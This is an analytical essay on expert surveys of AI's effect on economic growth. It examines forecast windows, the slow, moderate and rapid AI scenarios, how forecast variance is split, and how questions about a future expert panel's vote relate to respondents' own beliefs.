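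| Chance that growth reaches 30% in 2049 | 1% |
| Chance that growth reaches 30% in any year from 2025 to 2049 | 22% |

The last figure is so much larger than 1% because growth has 25 chances to reach the mark. It fails every time with a probability of 0.99 multiplied by itself 25 times, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 0.22$$

With a deadline of 2100, the same forecaster would say 53%.

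She treats each year as a separate draw, but a real boom would probably last more than a year. If booms lasted five years, and any given year still had a 1% chance of falling within one, the chance of a boom by 2049 would be only about 6%. Converting an answer about a deadline into a probability for a single year therefore requires knowing how long the respondent thinks a boom would last.

Questions about a named year have a different drawback, because recessions and recoveries swamp the trend. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015), a set of slides from a group studying climate models, reports that growth in high-income countries over the twentieth century had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 3.7 percentage points for single years and 0.7 points for 25-year averages. A careful forecaster might therefore give the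 same median for 2049 as for 2045–2049, but her 10th and 90th percentiles should be further apart for 2049. Readers who take the "2050" on the economic effects survey's charts for a single year will think the respondents were more confident than they were.

### The two windows of the economic effects survey

For the survey's two windows, Karger and colleagues report these median forecasts:

| Group | Unconditional, 2025–2029 | Unconditional, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
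|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

How much the two groups seem to disagree depends heavily on the forecast window. Under the rapid scenario, AI experts forecast growth only 0.4 points higher than economists did in the first window, but 1.8 points higher in the second. If the survey had stopped at 2030, the two groups would have appeared to nearly agree about how rapid AI progress would affect growth.

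The economists' unconditional median stayed the same, but their uncertainty grew. In the pooled distribution, which averages the economists' probability distributions, the standard deviation rose from about 1.5 to about 2.2 points. The true increase may be larger, because Karger's team capped the distributions at 10% growth to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating. But some of the increase is due to timing, because the first window had already begun when the economists answered.

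Under the rapid scenario, the economists' extra uncertainty at the longer horizon is mostly on the upside. Their median 10th percentile fell from 1.2% to 1.0%, while their median 90th percentile rose from 5.5% to 7.0%. Superforecasters widened their range at both ends, from 2.0–6.0% to 1.0–7.0%. So economists think AI is more likely to bring fast growth in the 2040s than in the 2020s, but their median forecasts barely show this.

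### Why the economists' median stays flat

In their written explanations, economists most often gave slow and uneven diffusion as the reason powerful AI would raise growth only modestly. They pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. This is a good reason to expect little effect by 2030, but a weaker one for the second window, which starts 14 years after the date of the AI scenarios. If diffusion takes twenty years, growth should be visibly faster by the late 2040s. If it takes forty, roughly the time between the first electric power stations and the surge in American factory productivity in the 1920s, most of the effect would come after 2050.

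Survey organisers can word a question to allow for the slow diffusion of AI. The Kent Clark Center, for example, asked a panel of economists whether the use of AI over the next ten years would substantially raise growth in income per person over the following two decades.

Population ageing could also keep the median flat by offsetting a growing contribution from AI. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, expect ageing to keep limiting the labour supply in most advanced economies and suggest that AI could counteract a slowdown in productivity.

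The economists' productivity forecasts fit this explanation. Their median forecast for TFP growth rises by 0.3 points between the windows, which in the standard growth model adds about 0.45 points to growth in output per worker. Their forecast for GDP growth stays the same, so something must subtract about 0.45 points. Under the rapid scenario, TFP growth rises from 2.0% to 2.5%, which would add 0.75 points, but GDP growth rises by only 0.2 points, a gap of 0.55 points. The two gaps are close, as one would expect if the economists made the same allowance for a slower-growing labour force in both forecasts.

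Official forecasters expect GDP growth to slow. The two long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison put it at about 2% in the late 2020s and at 1.3% and 1.6% in the late 2040s. The economists' forecast stays at 2.5%, which is about half a point above the official forecasts in the late 2020s and about a point above them in the late 2040s. This widening gap implies a growing boost from AI or something else.

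However, the economists' forecasts of labour force participation fit the ageing explanation less well. They expect the participation rate to fall by about 0.5% a year until 2030, but only by about 0.2% a year on average over the following two decades. Participation would therefore hold back growth less after 2030 than before. For labour force growth to slow by half a point, growth in the adult population would have to drop sharply, so ageing probably explains only part of the flat median.

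Alternatively, respondents may fall back on the historical average when they can't picture the future. This seems to fit the superforecasters' unconditional forecasts of 2.5% GDP growth and 1.0% TFP growth in both windows, which are close to the recent rates of 2.4% and 0.97%. It is less convincing for the economists, who expect faster TFP growth and much lower participation by 2050, but the published medians can't rule it out. An economist who thinks AI will make up for ageing and one who copies the recent average would both forecast GDP growth of 2.5%. If the organisers also asked for a forecast with AI held at its 2025 capabilities, the first might say 1.5%, while the second would presumably say 2.5% again.

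Finally, growth could rise after 2030 and fall back before 2045, as on the boom path in the previous section. The survey provides no evidence on whether experts expect this, but a third forecast window in the 2030s would have shown it.

The AI experts' forecasts need a different explanation. Under the rapid scenario, their median forecast for TFP growth rises from 1.9% to 2.5%, about the same increase as in the economists' median, but their median for GDP growth rises by 1.6 points. Faster TFP growth would account for only about 0.9 points of that increase. The AI experts may expect machines to do the work of many more people, which would raise output without necessarily raising TFP, or they may not have checked that their two forecasts were consistent.

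### Forecasts to 2100 and 2300

Researchers have asked experts about growth over much longer periods, mainly to study climate change, because larger economies tend to emit more greenhouse gases. *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared an expert survey with a statistical model. The survey asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average yearly growth in real GDP per person. According to ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth and its potential climate effects*, the researchers looked at 2010–2050 and 2010–2100 for the world, the US, China and three country income groups.

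The central forecast for world growth to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The average person in 2100 would be 2.4 times as rich as in 2010 if growth were one standard deviation below the central forecast, and 17 times as rich if it were one standard deviation above. Both the expert forecasts and the statistical model showed much more uncertainty than climate studies had assumed. A University of Illinois press release, *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), puts the chance that greenhouse gas concentrations will exceed those in the most severe standard scenario at more than 35%.

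The experts also disagreed about how uncertain growth is. The Modeling Uncertainty Project slides, which report interim results from the first 11 experts, fit a normal curve to each person's answers. The curves' means range from 0.6% to 4.3% a year, and their standard deviations from 0.17 to 2.16 percentage points. One expert was almost sure that growth over the 90 years would average within half a percentage point of 2.3%.

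A standard deviation of 1.1 points is half the 2.2 points in the economists' pooled forecasts for 2045–2049. Average growth varies less over 90 years than over five because good and bad spells partly cancel out. The smaller spread doesn't mean that the experts found the whole century easier to predict, since even a small error in the average rate compounds over 90 years into a large error in the level of GDP.

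Long windows also hide changes that come late. If growth doubled from 2% to 4% in 2050 and stayed there, the average for 2010–2100 would be only 3.1%. An early plan for the survey, *Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth*, had four successive windows, the first ending in 2025 and the last in 2100. Separate answers for each window would have shown when experts expected growth to change.

The time horizon affects how much the survey can tell us about explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, assesses whether world output will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. As evidence against such growth, he notes that every expert in the 2018 survey thought it at least 90% likely that average growth to 2100 would be below 5%. He says the answers are strictly compatible with a 9% chance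 of explosive growth, though he doubts that the experts thought it nearly that likely.

The answers are compatible with a much higher chance of explosive growth. Eighty years of growth at 2% followed by ten years at 30% average 4.8% a year, so an expert who was certain that explosive growth would begin in 2090 could have given the same answer as everyone else. I doubt any of the experts had this in mind, but a forecast of average growth can't rule it out.

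Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, surveyed growth experts in 2019 and 2020. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews of about two hours each with ten experts, including Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robert Gordon and Chad Jones. The experts forecast GDP per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. For each date they gave five percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th. The interviewers asked for levels of GDP per person and offered a spreadsheet to experts who preferred to think in growth rates.

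The experts also answered 11 questions whose answers the interviewers already knew, so that the team could give more weight to the experts who judged their own uncertainty well. In one question, they learned that the Congressional Budget Office's two-year forecasts of US growth had missed by 1.08 points on average, and had to estimate the average miss of its five-year forecasts.

Most of the experts' median forecasts implied slower growth than over the past hundred years. In their combined forecast, average growth to 2300 has a 1% chance of being below −0.6% a year and a 1% chance of being above 4.4%. Over 280 years, the lower rate would shrink income per person by about four-fifths, and the higher one would multiply it by about 170,000. Rennert and colleagues found that the combined range was still narrower than that of a statistical model based on past growth. Some of the widest individual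 ranges came from experts who allowed for unprecedented events. The team excluded one expert's forecasts because they included the end of civilisation, which would have stretched the combined range much further.

Neither team designed its survey around AI. Christensen and colleagues showed their experts growth rates for 1900–2000 but, as Davidson points out, told them nothing about how advanced AI might speed up growth. Experts in the later survey named rapid technological progress most often as a cause of high growth, but the published results don't separate AI from other technologies.

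The long windows also make the results hard to compare with those of AI surveys, because high growth is much easier to sustain for a few years than for a century. In the historical data that Rennert and colleagues used, the fastest growth over 50 years was 7.0% a year, in Equatorial Guinea, but no country had exceeded 3% a year over 100 years. If growth averaged 5% until 2300, the average person would earn more than $10 billion a year. The AI experts' forecast of 5.3% growth in 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario is compatible with even a low forecast of average growth to 2300, because five years at 5.3%, in 280 years that otherwise averaged 1.5%, would raise the average by less than 0.1 percentage points.

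## What happens when respondents are told to assume a pace of AI progress?

Two economists may both forecast 2.5% growth for different reasons. One thinks AI progress is about to stall. The other expects machines to outperform most professionals by 2030, but thinks firms will need decades to reorganise around them. If the survey organisers ask both to assume that AI advances rapidly, the first may raise their forecast to 5% while the second stays near 2.5%, which shows whether each economist's original forecast reflected doubt about the technology or about its effect on the economy.

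Karger and colleagues asked for conditional forecasts because they think people who argue about AI and growth tend not to separate what AI will be able to do from how those abilities would affect the economy. Their respondents gave the probability of each of three scenarios, then forecast growth under each one.

### The three scenarios

Each scenario is a few paragraphs about what AI can do at the end of 2030. In brief:

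| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature like a good PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Helps human researchers improve solar cells or fusion parts quickly | Does years of research in months or days |
| Software | Handles half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Handles almost all jobs of up to 5 days | Beats every human freelancer |
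| Writing | Decent short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would accept | Prize-winning novels, plus the film and the contracts |
| Robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do the same in any US home at human speed | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Cars | None can drive everywhere | Drive anywhere a person can | Drive far more safely than people, even off-road |

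Karger's team told respondents to consider AI's capabilities, not its adoption, since regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI out of work it can do. A capability counts if some AI system can do the task about as reliably as a human professional, for no more than the professional's time would cost. A respondent can therefore assume the rapid scenario and also assume that hospitals and courts hardly use AI. The team also warned that AI might advance faster in some areas than in others, and asked respondents to judge which scenario fitted best overall.

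### Do the forecasts add up?

Anyone who gives a chance for each scenario and a growth rate under each has also implied an unconditional forecast, which is the average of the three rates weighted by the chances. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. (They did so indirectly, by predicting how a future panel of experts would vote.) Their median growth forecasts for the first window were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. The weighted average is

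$$0.386 \times 2.0 + 0.474 \times 2.6 + 0.140 \times 3.3 \approx 2.47$$

which rounds to 2.5%, the same as their unconditional median.

If a forecaster's beliefs are consistent, her overall mean equals the probability-weighted average of her means under the scenarios, but the same isn't necessarily true of her medians. For example, a forecaster might see an 86% chance of slow or moderate progress, with growth very close to 2.3%, and a 14% chance of rapid progress, with growth very close to 20%. Her mean is 4.8%, but her median is about 2.3%, because she thinks growth will most likely be near that figure and the size of the boom doesn't affect the median. She could consistently report a median of 2.3% even though the weighted average of her scenario medians is 4.8%.

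Medians are also hard to combine across scenarios, because the median under each scenario may come from a different person. For the second window, the AI experts' median forecasts were 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3% under the three scenarios, from slow to rapid, and 3.0% unconditionally. A weighted average of the three scenario medians equals 3.0% only if the slow scenario has a weight of more than 70%, but the median AI expert gave it a 30% chance. Each expert could still have been consistent. Their forecasts were widely spread, with a quarter of them at 10% or more under the rapid scenario, and the medians of such lopsided forecasts needn't average out to the unconditional median.

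The close match for the economists is also weaker evidence than it looks that they weighed the scenarios carefully. Their medians for the three scenarios are so close together that almost any sensible weights give about 2.5%, and equal weights give 2.6%. Forecasting for the moderate scenario alone gives a similar figure. One economist wrote that their unconditional forecast matched the moderate scenario, and a superforecaster based theirs on the slow scenario. Karger's team also asked experts to revisit inconsistent forecasts and dropped some that were still inconsistent, which would have improved the match.

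Limited experimental evidence suggests that some people don't average over possible worlds when they make predictions. In a master's thesis, *Predictions in the Surprisingly Popular Method*, Hanswijk (2017) asked respondents, mostly students, to predict how others would answer yes-or-no questions. They made one ordinary prediction, one assuming the correct answer was yes, and one assuming it was no. About a third seemed to base the ordinary prediction on both worlds, and another third on only the more likely one. The rest made the same prediction for both worlds. Asking people beforehand how confident they were made no difference. The tasks were hard and the rewards small, and economists forecasting growth may do better. But if many of them also consider only the most likely scenario, their unconditional forecasts leave out the 14% chance of rapid progress.

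### What the scenarios leave open

The first forecast window ends at the beginning of 2030, nearly a year before the date the scenarios describe. One respondent could assume that the rapid scenario's capabilities arrive late in 2030 and affect growth in the window only through the investment that precedes them. Another could assume that AI improves steadily from 2026 and that firms are using something close to those capabilities by 2028. The economists' 3.3% is therefore partly a forecast of growth in the run-up to powerful AI, and is less informative about how such AI would affect the economy once it existed.

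Karger's team left adoption unspecified because it was one of the things they wanted economists to judge. The scenarios don't specify government policy either. In the main part of the survey, the median economist forecast 3.3% growth for the first window under the rapid scenario. In the policy part, the median was 3.0% under the same scenario with none of the six proposed policies in force. Some economists may have expected rapid progress to prompt helpful policies, such as more public spending on AI, but the gap is also small enough to be noise.

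For the second window, the most important thing left unspecified is AI's further progress. Respondents had to make their own assumptions about the fourteen years between the end of 2030 and the start of 2045, and their written explanations show that these assumptions differed widely. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every scenario, with only the timing differing. Another thought that AI would level off somewhere, and that its state in 2030 would set a minimum for 2050 but otherwise be of little help in predicting it. The same economist pointed out that if firms finished adopting AI by 2045, growth over the next five years could be quite ordinary.

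Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, discussed it in the blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). The blogger expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s under both the rapid and the moderate scenario, but a couple of years later under the moderate one. The blogger concedes that this reading of the scenarios probably didn't match what the organisers meant. In LEAP's version of the survey, the blogger had forecast growth of 32% a year for 2030 to 2050.

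The economists' median forecasts for the second window are 2.0% under the slow scenario and 3.5% under the rapid one. If many respondents think AI will become very capable by 2045 in every scenario, the 1.5-point gap would reflect only the effect they expect from getting powerful AI earlier, and would understate how much they expect from it overall. Organisers could avoid this by describing what AI can do at the start of the window they ask about.

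### Learning that AI advanced, or making it advance

Respondents who forecast growth under the rapid scenario are estimating how fast they would expect the economy to grow if they learned that AI had advanced that quickly. Their forecasts can differ from their estimates of how much growth rapid AI progress would cause, even if they make no mistakes, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose that AI has no effect on growth. Growth will average 3% if the US avoids a serious trade war and 2% if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. A trade war would make chips scarce, so the chance of rapid AI progress is 20% without one and 5% with one. If a forecaster learns that AI advanced rapidly, she should raise her probability that there was no trade war from 50% to 80% and forecast growth of 2.8%. If she learns that AI did not advance rapidly, she should forecast about 2.5%. The 0.3-point difference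 between the two forecasts comes entirely from trade policy.

Economists' forecasts for the first window differ by 1.3 points between the slow and rapid scenarios, and some of that gap could have a similar origin. One superforecaster expected lower growth under slow progress because companies would presumably spend less on data centres. That inference is reasonable, but it concerns construction spending rather than what AI can do. The gap could also understate AI's effect. If an arms race with China makes rapid progress more likely, respondents told to assume rapid progress would also have reason to expect disrupted trade, which would lower their growth forecasts.

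For the policy questions, Karger's team explicitly asked respondents to judge the causal effect of each policy in isolation, ignoring the political or other conditions that might lead a government to adopt it. Without that instruction, someone told to assume a universal basic income might reason that Congress would pass one only after mass layoffs, and so forecast low employment. Some respondents did write that rapid AI progress would make a basic income inevitable.

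Organisers could ask about AI in the same way, by telling respondents to suppose that researchers discover by chance a method that produces the rapid scenario's capabilities, and that the economy is otherwise as the respondents expected. This would produce a causal forecast, which a government needs when deciding whether to speed AI up or slow it down. A budget office that wants to know what tax revenue to expect if AI progresses rapidly needs the conditional forecast that the survey collected.

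### Is the slow scenario slow enough?

LEAP uses the same three scenarios. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard objected that even the slow one may pull answers upwards. Bouchard thought it described artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) or something close to it, leaving respondents who expected little progress without an option that fitted them. Bouchard would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI more or less stagnates until 2031.

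Connacher Murphy replied that LEAP had asked respondents which scenario would best match reality, so those who expected no progress at all could choose the slow scenario. Adding scenarios would also have made the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. The team had tried a version with a section on current capabilities. Murphy added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which is the opposite of Bouchard's complaint.

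Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the Forecasting Research Institute, defended the question by pointing to its results. LEAP's experts gave the slow scenario only about 28%, and they would presumably have given it much more if they had thought it set a very high bar. Bouchard answered that this kind of argument could be made whatever the results were. If the slow scenario had received 95%, a defender could have said that respondents had seen past the framing. That reply is fair, but the 28% figure is still some evidence against the strongest form of the complaint, that experts found the slow scenario absurdly ambitious. Tereick also accepted that an option for progress slower than all three scenarios might have helped.

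Murphy's reply defends the scenario probabilities well, but it makes the growth forecasts harder to interpret. If people choose the best match, the slow scenario covers every future from complete stagnation to somewhere short of the moderate scenario. But the GDP question in the economic effects survey asked for growth "assuming the slow AI progress scenario". Some respondents will have assumed the scenario as written. Others may have allowed for stagnation as well and lowered their forecasts a little. The weighted sum above is valid only if respondents allowed for the full range of futures, because the probabilities refer to everything that matches a scenario best. The same ambiguity affects the rapid scenario, which as a best match also covers AI far more advanced than its text describes.

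At the bottom of the range, this probably matters little for growth forecasts. The economists' median under the slow scenario was 2.0%, the same as the typical medium-run forecast from government agencies and private forecasters, and an economist who assumed no further AI progress would have little reason to forecast much lower growth. At the top it could matter a lot, because a few respondents expect growth above 20% from AI that advances well beyond the rapid scenario.

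### The slow scenario in December 2026

Some of the slow scenario is already out of date. It lists things that AI can do by the end of 2030 and things that it still can't do. If AI gains one of the listed abilities sooner, that part of the scenario has come true early, but once AI can do something the scenario rules out, nobody can assume the scenario as written.

In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to hard problems, and breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run labs. AI had passed that limit by December 2026, at least in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where it had solved well-known open problems. This is still short of the rapid scenario, whose examples are new materials and cancer cures, which require experiments as well as reasoning.

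The software clause describes an ability that AI probably already has. The scenario requires success on only about half of eight-hour freelance jobs, and models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The moderate scenario requires much more, with AI handling nearly all jobs of up to five days.

AI's ability to write proofs and code isn't evidence of what robots can do. In the slow scenario, robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional human guidance. In December 2025, Bouchard noted that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for robots that could do various household chores was mid-2032. If that is right, robots could still fall short of the slow scenario at the end of 2030, years after AI exceeded the scenario's limits on research.

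If AI progressed rapidly in research but slowly in robotics, respondents would have to decide which scenario best matched that world. An economist who thinks growth depends mainly on new ideas might call it rapid, while one who thinks growth depends on construction, care work and transport might call it slow. Their forecasts for two different scenarios would then describe the same world. Karger's team asked respondents to divide 100 points among five areas of AI according to economic importance, and those answers could help identify such cases.

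If the survey were repeated now, respondents told to assume the slow scenario would have to imagine AI losing abilities it already has, or ignore the part about research without saying so. If most ignored that part, their growth forecasts might rise because they were assuming a different scenario, but the rise would look like a change in their views about the economy.

By February 2026, experts already thought the slow scenario was less likely. The median economist in LEAP gave it a 25% probability, compared with 40% in the economic effects survey, and gave the rapid scenario 20% instead of 10%. Weighting the three median growth forecasts for the first window by LEAP's probabilities, scaled to add up to 100%, raises their average only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.6%.

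### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Karger and colleagues used the conditional forecasts to study why experts disagree about growth. They split the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, into four parts. Respondents had given 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for only two cases, the unconditional one and the rapid scenario. The team fitted a normal (bell-shaped) curve to each person's answers in both cases. It then worked out what that person must expect if progress is not rapid. If $p$ is the chance of rapid progress, and $g_u$ and $g_r$ are mean growth overall and under rapid progress, mean growth otherwise is

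$$g_{sm} = \frac{g_u - p\,g_r}{1-p}$$

For a forecaster with an overall mean of 2.5%, a rapid-scenario mean of 3.3% and a 14% chance of rapid progress, this gives a mean of about 2.4% for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. A similar calculation gives the variance, and the team left out people for whom the result was negative, since a variance can't be. Neither calculation uses the separate forecasts that people gave for the slow and moderate scenarios.

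The team then pooled everyone's curves and divided the total variance, first by scenario and then by forecaster. For economists and AI experts together, the results were:

| Source of the spread in GDP forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty within a scenario | 79.1% | 69.1% |
| Disagreement between forecasters within a scenario | 15.5% | 26.3% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.1% | 4.2% |
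| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.4% | 0.3% |

About 95% of the variance lies within scenarios, and most of that is forecasters' own uncertainty. Even if they knew how fast AI would advance, they would still be very unsure about growth. The second and fourth rows show that experts disagree far more about growth within a scenario than about which scenario will happen. This led Karger's team to its main conclusion, that experts disagree mainly about AI's economic effects and much less about its capabilities.

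The method can reveal disagreement about capabilities when it matters. The paper's appendix gives an invented example with two forecasters. One sees a 40% chance of rapid progress and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other sees a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%, respectively. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for 3%.

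For the real experts, the fourth row was bound to be small. It depends on how much they disagree about the chance of rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the growth gap between the scenarios. The published shares imply that this gap averages only about one percentage point in the first window. By a rough calculation, even if half the experts had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain it wouldn't happen, their disagreement would have made up no more than about a tenth of the variance. The fourth row is tiny because most of the experts don't expect the pace of progress to change growth much, which is itself a belief about economics and supports the team's conclusion. They still disagree about AI progress, since the middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario anything from 17% to 60%.

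Merging the slow and moderate scenarios puts some disagreement about capabilities in the second row, but the effect is small. The economists' medians for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart in the first window, and keeping the scenarios separate would have moved roughly 1% of the variance.

A bigger problem is that the second row includes disagreements that have nothing to do with AI. One superforecaster explained a forecast of 1.8% by pointing to corruption, low consumer confidence and falling immigration. Someone could reject that view of the American economy and still have identical views on AI. About 70% of the disagreement within scenarios in the first window arises under slow or moderate progress, where such factors probably have a large effect on forecasts. A better measure would be the difference between each person's forecasts under the slow and rapid scenarios. A pessimist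 who forecasts 1% and 2% and an optimist who forecasts 3% and 4% disagree about growth but agree that rapid progress adds one percentage point.

The second row may also include disagreement about capabilities, because people who assume the rapid scenario can have different kinds of AI in mind. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say it would weaken their conclusion. They think the effect is small because respondents who departed from the text mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That is reassuring about 2030 but not about the 2040s, because the scenarios don't describe AI in that decade. Disagreement within scenarios rises from 15.5% of the variance in the first window to 26.3% in the second. This could be because people imagined different AI in the later period, or because they agreed about the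 AI but disagreed about how fast firms would adopt it.

These two explanations may not be fully separable. Bayesian Investor argues that the distinction between capabilities and diffusion makes sense for the next few years but not for ten years or more. Economists expect slow diffusion because existing firms are slow to reorganise and hire. If AI could start and run new companies staffed mostly by AI, those companies could displace the slow ones. A forecaster who expects diffusion to take decades is also assuming that AI won't be able to do this.

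The economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion to Karger's team. He thinks forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can substitute for human work. Karger and colleagues quote him: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists estimates of the extra growth AI will bring, including 1.5% a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8% from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

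Cunningham and the Karger team could both be right about the forecasts they studied. The public debate includes people who expect AI to do nearly all work within a decade or two, and Karger and colleagues accept that their sample and scenarios may not capture the most extreme expectations. The 10% cap on the pooled curves also reduces the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth. Cunningham could point to the gap between economists and AI experts under the rapid scenario, which widens from 0.4 points in the first window to 1.8 in the second. The groups nearly agree about the years for which the scenario specifies what AI can do, and disagree more about later years, when they have to imagine its abilities themselves. Karger's team could reply that economic effects take time to appear, so disagreement about them would also appear late.

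A further question to the same people could help explain why economists and AI experts disagree about growth in the 2040s. The organisers could ask them to assume that by 2045 AI and robots can do every job more cheaply than people, and to forecast growth over the following five years. If the two groups then gave similar forecasts, most of their present disagreement would be about AI capabilities. If the economists still said 3.5% and the AI experts said 10%, it would be mostly about economics.

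## Does asking how a future panel will vote reveal what respondents believe?

The probabilities that surveys attach to the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios come from an indirect question. Respondents predict how a panel of experts will judge AI progress at the end of 2030, and their predictions can differ from their own view of how likely each scenario is. Three questions are easy to confuse here:

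- Belief question: what is the chance that AI progress will be rapid?
- Winner question: what is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- Share question: what percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

In the summer of 2025, LEAP's organisers asked their panel the share question. The average expert answered 23%, and Murphy and colleagues at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, as if they had asked the belief question. A footnote described the 23% as something closer to an answer to the winner question. Karger's team asked the winner question in the economic effects survey.

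In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard compared the mix-up to reading a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that he will win. The forecaster might put his chance of winning at 70% or 90%, depending on how sure they are about the vote share.

### Predicting which scenario wins

A forum writer called titotal showed how answers to the winner question can differ from beliefs. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she expects the panel to choose "rapid" with a probability of 90%. If it isn't, she still sees a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid". Her answer to the winner question should be

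$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 0.36$$

so she would report 36% while believing 23%. The panel doesn't have to lean towards "rapid" for this to happen. If she thinks it has a 10% chance of being wrong either way, she should answer 28%.

titotal slightly overstates the problem by saying that the answer matches the belief only if the respondent thinks the panel can't be wrong. The two kinds of error can cancel out, as they would in the example if the chance of a mistaken "rapid" verdict were 3% instead of 20%. But when errors are equally likely in both directions, answers move towards 50%, which makes unlikely scenarios look more likely than respondents think they are.

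The median economist in the economic effects survey gave "rapid" a 10% chance of winning the panel's vote. If she thinks the panel has a 5% chance of error whether or not progress is rapid, her own probability of rapid progress is about 6%. If she thinks the chance of error is 10%, her own probability is zero. Economists who answered 10% therefore either trusted the panel a lot or didn't think about its mistakes, even though Karger's team had told them to allow for disagreement among the experts.

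A 20% chance that a large panel chooses the wrong scenario is high. A few eccentric votes wouldn't change the result, so many experts would have to make the same mistake. It is also unclear what would count as a mistake. If AI advances rapidly in research but slowly in robotics, a respondent and the panel could agree on all the facts and still choose different scenarios.

### Predicting a share of the vote

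The share question is harder to interpret. In titotal's example, the panel has 57 members and the only options are "rapid" and "not rapid". The respondent again thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and she expects 49 members to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't.

Her best answer depends on how the organisers score it. If the penalty is the square of her error, she should give the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances:

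$$0.23 \times 49 + 0.77 \times 13 \approx 21.3$$

That is 37% of the panel. If the penalty is simply the size of the error, she should give the median outcome, which is 13 members, or 23% of the panel. (The answers titotal published, 35% and 20%, contain arithmetic slips.) The second answer equals her belief only by coincidence, as one can see by changing the belief and keeping the same 49 and 13 votes:

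| Believed chance of rapid progress | Winner question | Share question, squared error | Share question, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 29% | 23% |
| 23% | 23% | 37% | 23% |
| 40% | 40% | 48% | 23% |
| 60% | 60% | 61% | 86% |

With these votes, the winner question recovers the belief exactly, because 49 members are always a majority and 13 never are. The share question doesn't, because someone who considers rapid progress impossible should still answer 23%, since she expects 13 members to choose "rapid" anyway. LEAP reported the same figure. The vote counts here are invented, so the match isn't evidence of what LEAP's experts believed, but the example shows that a share can reveal very little about belief.

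Sometimes the share question works well. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Nearly all of them will agree, so it seems that someone who sees a 49% chance of an eruption should answer 0% and someone who sees a 51% chance should answer 100%. This is true if the penalty is the size of the error. With squared errors, a person who sees a chance $p$ and answers $x$ expects a penalty of

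$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2$$

which is smallest when $x = p$. She should answer 49%, which is exactly what she believes. According to titotal, LEAP did use squared errors. But experts will probably disagree much more about AI scenarios than about eruptions, and respondents would have to know the scoring rule and work out what it implies.

### The correction and the case for asking about a panel

Bouchard raised the problem on 20 November 2025, after complaining separately that the report had left out the words "best matching". By 2 December, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report and its forum announcement. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

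The new wording describes the question correctly, but some respondents may have answered a different one. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, had told Bouchard that the figures were probabilities. In the discussion below Bouchard's post, Mathers admitted that he had mistaken the share question for the winner question, and called this decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. The question came with more than three pages of text, mostly scenario descriptions, and titotal noted that nothing at the end reminded respondents what to predict. Nobody knows how many others misread it, and it's impossible to tell from the answers because predicted shares and probabilities both add up to 100%.

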